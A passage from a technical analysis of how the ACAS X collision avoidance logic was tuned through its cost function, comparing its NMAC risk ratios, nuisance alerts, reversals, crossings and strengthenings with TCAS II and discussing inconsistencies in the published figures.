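| Pilot acceptability | Altitude crossings | No separate term in the published list |
| Pilot acceptability | Timing of alerts | None: it results from all the costs together |
| Pilot acceptability | Duration of alerts | Small reward for ending an alert |

Some metrics, such as the number of induced NMACs, cannot become terms in the cost function. An induced NMAC is one that an advisory caused, and analysts identify it by simulating the same encounter with and without the system and comparing the outcomes. The optimizer penalizes an NMAC whenever the aircraft end up too close, but it cannot add a further penalty for induced NMACs because it has no second version of the encounter to compare.

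Individual airports and areas of airspace also have no costs of their own, but this is because none of the table's state variables identifies the place or the operator. If the logic alerts too often near one airport, the team can only change a cost that applies everywhere or add an online cost.

Even a cost that corresponds directly to a performance metric only approximates it. The optimizer penalizes reversals in a simple model where aircraft accelerate at random, but the team counted reversals in simulations of recorded traffic. Raising the reversal cost usually reduces that count, but the team could only find out by how much by running a simulation.

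### The equal-or-better rule

The requirement that ACAS X equal or beat TCAS II on every metric is much stricter than the cost function. Dynamic programming minimizes a weighted sum, so a large enough gain on one count can make up for a loss on another. The rule forbids that exchange. If $m_i$ is the result on metric $i$, with lower values being better, and $w_i$ is its price, the two standards are:

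$$\text{minimize } \sum_i w_i m_i \qquad \text{versus} \qquad m_i^{\text{ACAS X}} \le m_i^{\text{TCAS}} \text{ for every } i$$

An example with invented results shows the difference, using the 2011 costs of 1 for an NMAC and 0.01 for an alert or a reversal.

| Per 100,000 encounters | TCAS II | Logic A | Logic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| Alerts | 50,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Reversals | 500 | 2,000 | 400 |
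| Total cost | 555 | 290 | 329 |

Logic A has the lowest total cost, but it fails the rule because it reverses its advice four times as often as TCAS II. Logic B passes. The team can make the computer prefer B by raising the reversal cost from 0.01 to about 0.035. (The example is not far-fetched: run 1 really did have nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS II.)

The higher reversal cost is the setting at which the optimizer produces acceptable logic. It does not mean that anyone now considers a reversal three and a half times as bad. One could read the costs in the 2011 table as how much collision risk an alert or a reversal is worth, but after this kind of tuning the costs no longer express that.

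With this rule, nobody has to agree on how many false alarms equal one NMAC, because TCAS II's performance sets a limit for each metric. But the rule doesn't help analysts choose between two versions that both pass. It also becomes harder to satisfy as analysts divide the results into more categories, and ACAS X has to match TCAS II wherever TCAS II performs very well, even if that performance doesn't matter much.

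The developers applied the rule flexibly. The logic from Run 9 strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS II and still went to the flight test. After six runs, Kochenderfer and colleagues reported 38% more alerts than TCAS II on approaches to parallel runways, and the team handled these approaches in a separate table for ACAS Xo, the version for special operations. Castle's plan had anticipated such compromises by calling for the people affected to understand and accept the trade-off between safety and unnecessary alerts. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) recommended accepting a newer version in Europe even though TCAS II remained better in a few types of encounter.

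### Simulated traffic for measuring safety

NMACs are so rare in real traffic that recordings contain too few to measure a risk ratio. The team therefore generated millions of artificial encounters from the model based on nine months of US radar data. Katz and colleagues explain that such a model usually has one part that draws a starting situation for both aircraft and another that draws the changes in their motion at each later step. Both parts preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes.

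A European encounter model was used to check whether the logic also worked outside US traffic patterns. Both models can show how often NMACs happen when pilots respond in the standard way. They are less useful for measuring nuisance, because a model of the whole airspace contains few examples of any one procedure.

The team built small models of individual procedures, in which aircraft passed 500 or 1,000 ft apart vertically, approached parallel runways, or flew en route three nautical miles apart. Analysts could vary the speeds and distances, or add a pilot or controller error. Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that collecting enough real examples of some of these variations would take decades. Because analysts choose which variations to include, the alert rate in such a model is not an estimate of the rate in service.

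The team also reused the stress tests from the development of TCAS. Engineers had created these by altering pairs of flight paths recorded before TCAS existed, so that conditions were more extreme than any in the recordings. Such tests can reveal a weakness but not how often it would matter. In 2013, Holland and colleagues still listed comprehensive stress testing as future work.

### Replaying encounters in which TCAS alerted

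To measure nuisance alerts in real traffic, the team replayed more than 100,000 encounters from 21 busy US terminal areas, the airspace around major airports. The encounters came from the TCAS Resolution Advisory Monitoring System (TRAMS). *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) explains how the FAA collected such data. While an advisory is active, the aircraft's transponder reports it in reply to a ground radar, about once every 4.6 seconds. Lincoln Laboratory combined these reports with the radar tracks and interpolated the tracks to one position per second.

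These recordings reflect real routes, altitudes and aircraft types, and they show how often TCAS II alerts when nothing is wrong. In 36,689 encounters from five terminal areas, Olszta and Olson attributed about 66% of the alerts to aircraft passing with a normal vertical separation of 500 ft, and 7% to aircraft leveling off 1,000 ft apart. The first group is large because TCAS II alerts when it projects that two aircraft will be close horizontally and less than 600 ft apart vertically. The 500 ft separation legally allowed between an airliner and a small aircraft flying visually falls within that threshold.

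However, the database contains only encounters in which TCAS had alerted, so a replay can show alerts that ACAS X would have avoided but almost none that it would have added. Suppose TCAS II alerts in 100 of 1,000 encounters, and a new logic alerts in 40 of those 100 and in 30 of the other 900. The new logic reduces alerts by 30%, but a replay of the 100 recorded encounters would show a 60% reduction.

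This selection also weakens one of the geographical findings. Holland and colleagues mapped the alerts from more than 27,000 encounters around New York and found no new areas where ACAS X alerted frequently. But the recordings included only encounters from places where TCAS had alerted, so they could hardly have revealed such an area.

The 2022 European evaluation avoided this problem by keeping radar encounters in which either ACAS Xa or TCAS II alerted in simulation. EUROCONTROL found about 60% fewer advisories with ACAS Xa. The logic and airspace differed from those in the 2013 test, but the result makes it unlikely that selection explains most of the reduction measured then.

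Another complication is that the recorded aircraft may already have been responding to the real TCAS advisory. EUROCONTROL removed the effect of recorded advisories from the flight paths when it built its own encounter model.

### Looking at single encounters

Analysts inspected hundreds of the replayed encounters by hand, especially those in which ACAS X and TCAS II behaved very differently. They found problems that don't show up in averages, such as an encounter from run 1 with ten reversals in 21 seconds. When they found a bad pattern, they described it in general terms and searched for it automatically in the rest of the data. Hundreds of encounters are less than 1% of the database, so this method depends on analysts choosing the right ones to inspect.

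They also used plots of the best advisory at each altitude and time before closest approach. For two level aircraft meeting head-on, TCAS II issues a preventive advisory about 26 seconds before they pass if they are 350 to 600 ft apart vertically, and a climb or descend advisory if they are closer. In the same plot for ACAS X, the alerting region is smaller, the first alerts come later, and there is no alert at 500 ft.

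Pilots flew with different versions of the logic in a flight deck simulator while doing their other tasks. This helped the team judge whether alerts were well timed and whether they lasted too long, which can't be determined by counting alerts. The simulator could not show how years of false alarms would affect a pilot's trust in the system.

### The results of run 9

All nine runs were substantially safer than TCAS II in the US encounter model. The table gives run 9's risk ratios as percentages of the NMACs that would occur without any system.

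| | TCAS II | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced NMACs | 1.62% | 0.809% | 50.2% |
| Unresolved NMACs | 1.90% | 0.67% | 66.0% |
| Total | 3.60% | 1.48% | 58.9% |

The two TCAS figures add up to 3.52%, not 3.60%. The 1.90% is probably a misprint for 1.98%, which would match both the total and the stated reduction of 66%.

ACAS X's advice induced half as many NMACs as TCAS II's, but unresolved NMACs fell even more. Induced NMACs therefore make up a larger share of the remaining cases, about 55% with ACAS X compared with 45% with TCAS II.

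Tuning for acceptability does not seem to have reduced safety. ACAS X's risk ratio was 46% lower than TCAS II's after six runs (0.0480 against 0.0896) and 59% lower after nine. But TCAS II's own risk ratio differs greatly between the two evaluations, so the test conditions must have changed, and comparing the two percentages gives only a rough idea of the progress between them.

The size of the alert reduction is less certain. Holland and colleagues give it as 59% in their abstract and summary table, but as 50% in their discussion of the results. The table also lists reductions of 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets. Any average of these three groups would be above 50%, so the lower figure probably comes from a different set of encounters.

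A year later, Castle gave a third figure, a reduction of only 30%, with Run 9 alerting in 98,546 encounters and TCAS II in 140,265. That count included parallel approaches and all military and formation flights, in which aircraft fly close together on purpose. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on which traffic the analysts include, although ACAS X alerted less in all three counts.

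The reduction ranged from 43% in the Seattle and Saint Louis terminal areas to 67% in Portland, and was 60% in New York. It varied more between classes of airspace, roughly in line with the share of TCAS alerts that come from normal vertical separation, which Olszta and Olson measured in five terminal areas.

| Airspace | TCAS alerts from normal 500 or 1,000 ft separation | Reduction with ACAS X |
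|---|---|---|
| Class A (above 18,000 ft) | 71% | 82% |
| Class B (around the busiest airports) | 77% | 74% |
| Class C (similar, also with mixed traffic) | 71% | 47% |
| Class D (around other airports with a control tower) | 40% | 25% |
| Class E (other controlled airspace) | 73% | 62% |

The reduction for Class E also covers some uncontrolled and special-use airspace. The small gain in Class D fits the pattern, because fewer of the alerts there come from the two kinds of encounter that the team had specifically tried to improve. Class C does not fit the pattern well.

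In encounters with 500 ft of separation, ACAS X issued 67% fewer alerts than TCAS II. For 1,000 ft, Holland and colleagues again give different reductions in the text (55%) and the summary table (71%).

Many of the alerts that disappeared had not required pilots to leave their flight path. Disruptive alerts, which do, fell by only 28%. When two level aircraft passed 500 ft apart, TCAS II gave only a preventive advisory, which tells pilots not to change altitude, in 90% of cases. Its designers intended this because a crew has little time to react if an aircraft that close suddenly climbs or descends, and the advisory warns them in advance. Olszta and Olson therefore cautioned that any attempt to remove these alerts must consider the effect on safety. The lower risk ratio suggests that ACAS X could do without many of them, but the simulation does not measure the value of keeping pilots aware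 of nearby traffic.

The FAA then flew a prototype in more than 120 encounter scenarios, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015). The plan was to keep the existing TCAS sensors and hardware so that any difference in the alerts would come from the new logic. A test of this size cannot confirm a risk ratio of 1.48%, especially since the aircraft have to stay safely apart. Katz and colleagues explain that such a test is useful for checking the simulations against real flights and finding out what pilots think of the alerts.

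## Reversals and altitude crossings

In the 2011 tests, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos found that the optimized logic reversed its advice in 0.08% of radar-based encounters with sensor errors, compared with 0.33% for TCAS II. In Run 1 of the tuning campaign, however, Holland and colleagues found that the logic reversed nearly five times as often as TCAS II on recorded traffic. In one encounter, it reversed ten times during a 21-second alert and still failed to resolve the encounter.

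The engineers fixed this by changing the costs. The optimizer had worked as intended, since the logic had issued the advisory with the lowest expected cost each second.

### Why every reversal was worth its price

With the 2011 reversal cost of 0.01, reversing lowered the total expected cost whenever it reduced the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. Suppose two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and the system has told the pilots of one to descend. New measurements then suggest that the intruder is descending too, but two seconds later they suggest that it is climbing after all. The risks below are invented.

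| Time | Current advice | Cost of keeping it | Cost of reversing it | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Descend | 4% risk: 0.040 | 0.010 + 1.5% risk: 0.025 | Reverse |
| 2 s | Climb | 4% risk: 0.040 | 0.010 + 1.5% risk: 0.025 | Reverse |
| 4 s | Descend | 4% risk: 0.040 | 0.010 + 1.5% risk: 0.025 | Reverse |

Each reversal appears to lower the expected cost by 0.015. After ten reversals, however, the reversal costs alone total 0.10, whereas keeping the first descend advisory had an expected cost of 0.04. The logic never compares these totals, because costs from earlier seconds are the same whatever the system does next and so do not affect later choices.

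Dynamic programming plans ahead, so the expected cost of a reversal includes the cost of any reversals that may follow. Further reversals are unlikely under the model, however. If each reversal has a one-in-ten chance of leading to another, all the later ones together add only about 0.001 to the expected cost. The chance of nine more following the first is one in a billion, so a long series has almost no influence on the table.

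The model underestimates the effect of sensor errors. The system accounts for uncertainty about where the aircraft are now, but Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos explain that its method disregards all future uncertainty. It can therefore treat a reversal as final even though the next noisy measurement may favor the other direction. In their radar-based tests, sensor errors raised the share of encounters with a reversal from 0.026% to 0.080%. Holland and colleagues do not say whether sensor errors caused the ten reversals.

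As with false alarms, the model does not include any loss of trust, so the penalty for a tenth reversal is no higher than for the first. A pilot who has heard "climb" and "descend" several times in ten seconds may well stop listening.

Even a perfectly obedient pilot could not have followed this advice, because pilots are normally assumed to take three seconds to start responding to a changed advisory, and here the advice changed about every two seconds. That probably explains why the encounter went unresolved. Even a single reversal is slow. If the pilot of an aircraft descending at 1,500 ft/min waits three seconds and then pulls up at the assumed one third of a g, the aircraft loses about 100 ft before it stops descending. Getting back to the altitude at which the pilot heard the reversal takes nearly 11 seconds in total.

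### A price and a prohibition

The tuning team raised the cost of a reversal and put an infinite cost on any reversal after the first.

A higher penalty on reversals removes those that bring the smallest benefit. In the example above, each reversal lowers the collision risk by 2.5 percentage points, so any penalty above 0.025 would stop them. But if the aircraft were closer together, and the risk were 30% without a reversal and 5% with one, reversing would again have the lower expected cost, and the same could happen two seconds later. A penalty high enough to prevent these repeated reversals would also prevent many first reversals that might avert a collision.

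Because no estimated benefit can outweigh an infinite cost, the team could rule out a second reversal while giving the first a moderate cost. TCAS II similarly allows only one reversal, when the current advisory is no longer expected to provide enough separation. It separately handles reversals for coordination, where one aircraft has to reverse because both chose the same direction at the same moment.

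A finite cost is enough to prohibit an action if it exceeds any cost the action could avoid. In the 2013 costs that Asmar lists, an NMAC costs 0.65 and a prohibited change of advisory costs 1.

The same list includes a reversal cost that depends on timing. A reversal costs 0.008 in the table, so it has to lower the probability of an NMAC by about 1.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. If it comes within ten seconds of the previous advisory, the onboard system adds an online cost of 0.05, which raises the threshold to about nine points. This would have discouraged most of the reversals in the 21-second alert without forbidding any. Asmar's list does not include the ban on second reversals, so it may describe a different version from run 9.

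Even if reversals are banned, the system can end a descend alert and start a climb alert a few seconds later, which to the pilots is effectively a reversal. With the 2011 costs, the new alert cost 0.01, the same as a reversal. Asmar's online costs for quick changes and quick new alerts, 0.05 each, discourage this. Asmar also counts these restarts as a separate metric.

The ban also requires the system to keep track of whether it has already reversed. The table's advisory variable records the current advisory but not how the system arrived at it. In the 2011 set, for example, an advisory to descend at 1,500 ft/min could replace a climb, which is a reversal, or a descent at 2,500 ft/min, which is a weakening. Designers could add a yes-or-no variable, which would make the table up to twice as large, or they could apply the ban online. Holland and colleagues do not say which method they used.

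When a ban is applied online, the optimizer calculates the table as if the ban didn't exist. Asmar describes this drawback for the coordination rule, which keeps two aircraft from choosing the same direction. If the ban on second reversals worked this way, the table would be calculated as if the system could still undo a first reversal, and the system would use its only reversal too readily. In Asmar's simulations of the coordination rule, moving one version of the rule into the table lowered the risk ratio from 0.0029 to 0.0023 but required five times as many states. Moving the simplest or the most elaborate version into the table made almost no difference.

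### If the intruder maneuvers again

The ban reduces protection when the intruder changes course twice. Suppose the pilots are descending and the intruder starts to descend as well, so the system issues a climb advisory. If the intruder then pulls up, the system can advise a faster climb, weaken the advisory or end the alert, but it can't send the pilots back down.

Holland and colleagues do not report how often a second reversal would have prevented an NMAC, but the number is probably small. A reversal takes so long to have an effect that there is seldom time for two, and even with the ban in place, run 9 had a much lower risk ratio than TCAS II. However, the simulated pilots all responded in the standard way, and an intruder is more likely to keep changing direction when somebody is not following instructions.

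Experience with TCAS II had already shown that too few reversals can be dangerous. Its reversals sometimes came late or not at all. Researchers identified this problem in early 2000, more than two years before the Überlingen collision, in encounters where both aircraft coordinate their advisories. They found it in uncoordinated encounters in late 2002. EUROCONTROL's SIR project, which began in 2003, worked on the problem. According to *TCAS RA Reversal*, version 7.1 now monitors whether aircraft comply with their advisories and reverses the advisory if one does not.

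ACAS X's ban on second reversals would not have blocked the reversal needed at Überlingen, because that reversal would have been the first. The ban would have blocked it if the system had already reversed once for a poor reason. Because an unnecessary first reversal can prevent a necessary one later, the team had good reason to examine first reversals as well.

### Judging a reversal by what came before it

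Analysts who inspected individual reversals accepted one only if the intruder had maneuvered after the first advisory and created an unsafe vertical chase, in which both aircraft climb or both descend. If the intruder had not maneuvered toward the aircraft, the system should have chosen a better first advisory.

One encounter that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated in 2011 would pass this test. The logic advised a descent to pass below the intruder, which then began to descend faster. Three seconds after the first advisory, before the pilot had started to respond, the logic reversed to a climb, and the aircraft passed 595 ft apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS II first advised a climb and reversed to a descent nine seconds later, when the pilot was already climbing. The vertical separation was 44 ft, and the encounter ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

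The cost function cannot easily express the analysts' test, because two encounters with different histories can arrive at the same state. In one, the intruder was climbing when the system advised a descent, and has since started to descend. In the other, the intruder was descending all along, and the advice was wrong from the start. If the altitudes, vertical rates, time remaining and current advisory are now the same, the table has only one entry for both encounters. A reversal therefore has the same cost in both, although the analysts would accept it only in the first.

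Designers could separate the two cases by adding the intruder's vertical rate at the first advisory as a sixth variable. Asmar's grid has 25 values for this rate, so the table could grow from about 15 million states to about 375 million. A coarser version, with only "climbing", "level" and "descending", would still triple the number of states.

Asmar used a simpler approach for encounters between two aircraft that both carry ACAS X. When the system receives a message about the intruder's advisory, it stores the intruder's vertical rate. An online cost then discourages changes of advice for a while, to give the other crew time to respond, unless a comparison with the stored rate shows that the intruder has since maneuvered in the wrong direction. This approach is close to the analysts' test, but it covers only coordinated encounters and is applied outside the optimization.

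The ordinary reversal cost has some influence on the first advisory. Because dynamic programming carries the cost of a likely reversal back to earlier seconds, a higher cost favors waiting until the intruder's direction is clearer. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that one benefit of the short delay before alerts between aircraft at nearly the same altitude is that the system avoids committing to a bad advisory it would later have to reverse. But a higher cost also discourages reversals that analysts would accept.

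In these simulations, the pilots receiving the advice always responded in the standard way, so only the intruder could make a reversal necessary. In service, pilots may fail to respond or may fly opposite to the advice, and TCAS II has rules for reversing its advice in that case. Under the analysts' criterion, such a reversal would count as unacceptable even if it prevented a collision.

By run 9, ACAS X issued fewer reversals than TCAS II, by 68% according to Holland and colleagues' text and 65% according to their summary table. They do not explain the difference. Either figure means the number of reversals had fallen to roughly one fifteenth of its level in run 1.

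### Altitude crossings

Many of the reversals in run 1 began as altitude crossings. The logic issued 54% more crossing advisories than TCAS II, then often reversed them when crossing was no longer the best option.

A crossing works only if both aircraft keep moving roughly as expected. If an aircraft is descending toward a climbing intruder, the system may advise the pilots to continue down through the intruder's altitude. If the intruder then levels off below them, the descent takes them toward it. Holland and colleagues show an encounter of this kind in which TCAS II mistakenly advised a crossing descent, reversed to a climb after the intruder leveled off, and finally advised the pilots to level off. In the same encounter, the final version of ACAS X waited slightly longer and issued a single advisory to level off, as the pilots had already intended to do.

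Pilots are reasonably reluctant to cross, because a crossing advisory looks like an error and may contradict their clearance from air traffic control. Controllers do not normally let aircraft cross altitudes when they are close together horizontally. The system therefore announces a crossing explicitly, for example with "Maintain Vertical Speed, Crossing Maintain".

Still, crossing is sometimes the safest choice. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 ft/min toward a level intruder 150 ft above it. During the pilot's five-second delay, it climbs another 125 ft. Decelerating at the standard quarter of a g, it needs about 40 ft more to stop climbing, so it will pass through the intruder's altitude whatever the system advises. A descend advisory would then take it through that altitude a second time, while continuing the climb would mean crossing only once.

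Holland and colleagues wanted crossings only when the aircraft were approaching each other quickly in altitude. This is easier to put into a cost function than the test for reversals, because the current altitudes and vertical rates show whether an advisory leads to a crossing. Holland and colleagues do not name the costs they changed, but Asmar's list has three for crossings. One adds 0.01, over four times the highest ordinary alert cost in the list, if the aircraft are more than 500 ft apart vertically. Another multiplies the cost of each unit of change in vertical rate by about 13 during a crossing, which favors letting pilots continue a climb or descent over asking them to start one. The third, a cost of 1, effectively prohibits purely preventive advisories during a crossing.

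By run 9, ACAS X issued 53% fewer crossing advisories than TCAS II. Much of this reduction came from the nearly 40% of TCAS II crossing encounters in which ACAS X gave no alert. In many of these, the aircraft were going to pass at a safe horizontal distance. Total alerts had fallen by about as much, so an alert from ACAS X was about as likely to involve a crossing as one from TCAS II.

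## Unneeded climbs and descents, and the rise in strengthenings

The first three runs of the tuning campaign alerted less often than TCAS II, but they told pilots to climb or descend more often. Holland and colleagues show this by separating climbs and descents, which are disruptive, from level-offs and preventive advisories, which mostly are not. Level-offs and preventive advisories decreased by more than climbs and descents increased, so the total number of alerts fell.

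The total number of alerts can fall while the system becomes more of a nuisance. Replacing two reminders to stay level with one unnecessary climb lowers the count by one, but the climb takes the aircraft off its altitude. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that a system tuned for the greatest possible separation may cause a second conflict with another aircraft, and that large deviations add to the workload of pilots and controllers.

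### One price for mild and severe advice

TCAS II picks the weakest advisory that gives enough separation. ACAS X has no such rule, so it favors a mild advisory only if its cost function assigns a higher cost to a severe one.

This problem could not arise with the 2011 cost function. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) describes a logic in which every alert began with a climb or descent at 1,500 ft/min and there was no level-off. All first advisories were equally severe, so a single alert cost was enough. The logic in the tuning campaign had the full set of TCAS advisories. The way the team fixed the fault implies that the early runs used the same alert cost for all of them, though Holland and colleagues never state this.

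If two advisories have the same alert cost, the logic picks the one with the lower expected future cost, however small the difference. Between a climb and a level-off, this will often be the climb, because it usually produces more separation.

Two other costs in the 2011 table would have had the same effect if the early runs used similar values. The table assigned a cost of 0.009 to a strengthening and zero to a weakening, so starting with a climb and weakening it later added less cost than starting with a level-off that might need strengthening.

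### Charging for the change in vertical rate

The repair had two parts. The tuning team raised the general alert cost and added a cost that grows with the gap between the advised vertical rate and the current one. The formula is unpublished, but the simplest cost of this kind would be:

$$C_{\text{alert}} = c_0 + c_1 \, |r_{\text{advised}} - r_{\text{current}}|$$

Here $c_0$ is the general alert cost, $c_1$ is the cost per unit of change, and the two $r$ terms are vertical rates. An advisory that pilots are already following requires no change, so its cost is only $c_0$. Adding this term doesn't enlarge the table, because the aircraft's own vertical rate is already one of the table's five variables.

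Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 ft/min toward an intruder below. A level-off would change its vertical rate by 1,500 ft/min, and a climb at 1,500 ft/min would change it by 3,000 ft/min. The costs in this example are illustrative, on a scale where an NMAC has a cost of 1.

| | No alert yet | Level off | Climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of what follows | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Total with a flat alert cost of 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
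| Total with an alert cost of 0.012, plus 0.002 per 1,000 ft/min of change | 0.030 | 0.019 | 0.020 |

With the flat cost, the logic orders a climb even though the climb is only slightly safer than the level-off. The new term makes the logic order the level-off instead.

Raising the general alert cost alone would not have fixed this, because a higher alert cost can remove unnecessary alerts but cannot make the remaining ones milder. At an alert cost of 0.020, the total cost would be 0.024 for the level-off and 0.022 for the climb, so the logic would still choose the climb. The choice would change only above 0.028, when the logic would give no alert.

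The new term still permits a climb where one is needed. In this example, the logic selects the climb only if it lowers the expected later costs by more than 0.003 compared with the level-off. If the aircraft were closer together and the expected later costs were 0.012 for the level-off and 0.004 for the climb, the totals would be 0.027 and 0.022, and the logic would select the climb.

The term remained in use after the flight test. In 2014, Castle listed a "vertical rate change cost" among the tuned parameters, along with the costs of reversals and strengthenings. The adopted standard does not include its cost function, but Stroeve writes in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that the function has an extensive set of costs for close encounters and for types of advisories.

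### Results for aircraft that pass as planned

Over the next six runs, level-offs and preventive advisories replaced many of the climbs and descents, and the total stayed low. Run 9 gave 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS II.

The total number of alerts had fallen by 50% or 59%, depending on which of the two published figures is right, so an alert from ACAS X was about 1.4 to 1.8 times as likely to be disruptive as one from TCAS II. This is partly a side effect of an improvement, since most of the alerts that disappeared were preventive, and removing those raises the share of climbs and descents among the rest.

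Kochenderfer and colleagues paid particular attention to two kinds of encounter in which the aircraft are safely separated by design. When two level aircraft pass 500 ft apart in visual conditions, the team wanted either no alert or only a preventive one, such as "Do not climb". When an aircraft levels off 1,000 ft from another, the team preferred "Level off" if an alert was necessary.

| Reduction compared with TCAS II | All alerts | Disruptive alerts |
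|---|---|---|
| 500 ft, after six runs | 56% | Not given |
| 500 ft, run 9 | 67% | 58% |
| 1,000 ft, after six runs | 78% | Not given |
| 1,000 ft, run 9, according to the text | 55% | 76% |
| 1,000 ft, run 9, according to the summary table | 71% | 55% |

The text and summary table of Holland and colleagues agree for 500 ft. They also report that non-disruptive alerts fell by 68%. The three percentages imply that only about a tenth of the TCAS II alerts in these encounters were disruptive, which fits the earlier finding that 90% were purely preventive.

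For 1,000 ft, the text gives 55% as the reduction in all alerts, but the table gives it as the reduction in disruptive alerts, so one of them is probably mislabeled. In the text, disruptive alerts fall more than total alerts, which fits the aim of replacing climbs with level-offs. But the table's 71% reduction in all alerts is closer to the 78% measured after six runs. Disruptive alerts fell by more than half in both versions.

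The disagreement has little effect on the US total. In the simulations after six runs, TCAS II alerted in 42,079 encounters with 500 ft of separation and 2,023 with 1,000 ft, while ACAS X alerted in 18,598 and 444. It matters more for other countries because, as Holland and colleagues note, 500 ft visual separation is rare outside the US and alerts during level-offs are frequent in Europe.

Disruptive alerts fell by more than half in both kinds of encounter but by only 28% overall, so the reduction in all other traffic must have been smaller than 28%. This other traffic includes real conflicts, where a climb or descent may be the right advice, and parallel approaches, where ACAS X still alerted more often than TCAS II after six runs. The published figures do not show whether unneeded climbs and descents fell in this other traffic.

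Some alerts remained even in the encounters that the team had targeted. Holland and colleagues suggest that these were caused by pilots holding their altitude imprecisely, aircraft that really did fail to level off, and sensor noise. The individual encounters they examined supported this. When an aircraft fails to level off, the alert is justified, and raising the alert cost further would suppress it along with the others.

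### Plots of the alerting region

Simulated alert counts show that a fault exists but not where it is in the table. To find it, the team used its color-coded plots of the best advisory at each altitude and time. In a simplified example from Kochenderfer and colleagues, the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 ft/min toward a level intruder. The plot shows "descend" when the aircraft is 200 ft below the intruder and 20 seconds from a potential collision. In a nearby region of the plot, the best action is to climb even though the aircraft is below the intruder, because it no longer has time to stop climbing and pass underneath.

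If the colored region covers a separation that aircraft routinely fly, the logic will produce nuisance alerts there. If the region's color indicates a climb where a level-off would be enough, the advice is too severe. After changing a cost, engineers can plot the new table the same way and check whether the region has shrunk or changed color. Holland and colleagues write that the plots suggested improvements in some cases where ACAS X did worse than TCAS II.

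The plots also helped confirm results. Run 9's plot for level aircraft meeting head-on shows no alert at 500 ft of separation, which agrees with the 67% drop in alerts for such encounters in recorded traffic. Some alerts remained because recorded aircraft do not fly perfectly level and the simulated sensors are not perfectly accurate.

Each plot covers only a small part of the table. Katz and colleagues call such plots slices because they vary two of the five variables and hold both vertical rates and the current advisory fixed. The slice that Holland and colleagues published has both aircraft level, so it cannot show whether the new term replaces climbs with level-offs, since an aircraft that is already level does not need to level off. Checking this requires a slice in which the aircraft is climbing or descending.

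People outside the project have used the same method on the finished system. In *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, van Beek (2021) drew plots for both systems to help explain what she called the "black box" logic of ACAS Xa. She ran a separate simulation for each combination of altitude and time, and recorded which advisory came and when. The points formed an irregular grid because she could not choose when the system would alert.

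### One level-off in place of three advisories

Holland and colleagues replayed a crossing encounter in which two aircraft flew courses at right angles and the descending crew meant to level off 500 ft from the other aircraft. TCAS II gave three advisories (descend, climb, level off), and run 9 gave only one (level off).

To end the alert, TCAS II also announced "clear of conflict" well after the aircraft had passed, while run 9 did so shortly after closest approach.

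Run 9's slightly later alert helped here because the intruder's climb was about to end. The vertical-rate term probably helped too, because a level-off is a smaller change than a climb for a descending aircraft.

A year earlier, Kochenderfer and colleagues had published a similar encounter with exact times, using the logic as it stood after six runs.

| Time | TCAS II | ACAS X after six runs |
|---|---|---|
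| 31 s | Descend, crossing | |
| 33 s | Climb | |
| 40 s | Level off | Do not descend |
| 52 s | | Clear of conflict |
| 54 s | *Closest horizontal approach* | *Closest horizontal approach* |
| 59 s | Clear of conflict | |

The TCAS II alert lasted 28 seconds and contained three instructions. The first reversal came after two seconds, before a typical pilot would have begun to respond. The ACAS X alert lasted 12 seconds and asked for no change in the flight path. It ended early, two seconds before closest approach, possibly in part because the logic receives a small reward for ending an alert.

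The developers chose both encounters as illustrations, so these two examples do not show how common the improvement was. The summary table is better evidence, and shows that run 9 produced 98% fewer "complex sequences" and 96% fewer "yo-yo" alerts than TCAS II, although Holland and colleagues do not define either term.

### More strengthenings, almost no weakenings

Strengthenings were the exception to these improvements, occurring 6% more often than with TCAS II. Holland and colleagues attribute the increase to how ACAS X chooses advisories: it starts with the least disruptive one it calculates to be safe, and strengthens it if the separation keeps shrinking.

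TCAS II often issues a climb or descent first and then weakens it to a level-off. In one of Stroeve's simulations, two level aircraft were 84 ft apart vertically. TCAS II issued a climb advisory to the upper one and a descend advisory to the lower one, then level-off advisories to both, and they passed 684 ft apart. In the replayed traffic, TCAS II weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

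A rough calculation for an aircraft descending at 1,500 ft/min shows the risks of each approach. It uses the standard pilot model, in which pilots respond to a first advisory after 5 seconds and to a later one after 2.5 seconds, and assumes that they change their vertical rate at 0.25 g each time.

| Advice | Altitude 20 s after the first advisory, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Climb at once | 95 ft above |
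| Level off, then climb 8 s later | 35 ft above |
| Level off only | 164 ft below |

If a climb is needed, starting with a level-off reduces separation by 60 ft, which is a lot when an NMAC means passing within 100 ft. If a level-off would have been enough, an immediate climb takes the aircraft about 260 ft higher than necessary within 20 seconds, and it is still climbing. Most TCAS II alerts come during normal operations, so cases where a level-off is enough are probably much more common. Cases that need a climb are more dangerous, but run 9 was still much safer than TCAS II overall. On these figures, starting with a level-off looks reasonable.

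However, the preference for mild advice is unlikely to explain all the strengthenings. In tests with sensor errors, the optimized logic of 2011 already strengthened its advice far more often than TCAS II, even though every alert at that time began with a full climb or descent.

Late alerts are a likely cause of the rise in strengthenings. An aircraft that starts to maneuver later has less time to gain separation and is more likely to need a faster climb or descent. In the head-on plot, run 9 issues its first advisory later than TCAS II but strengthens it earlier. Smith found a related effect in simulated parallel approaches, where lowering the alert cost produced more alerts but fewer strengthenings. The size of the effect varied greatly with the other settings, and parallel approaches are unusual traffic. Still, Smith's result suggests that the higher alert cost, which was half of the repair,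 itself added some strengthenings.

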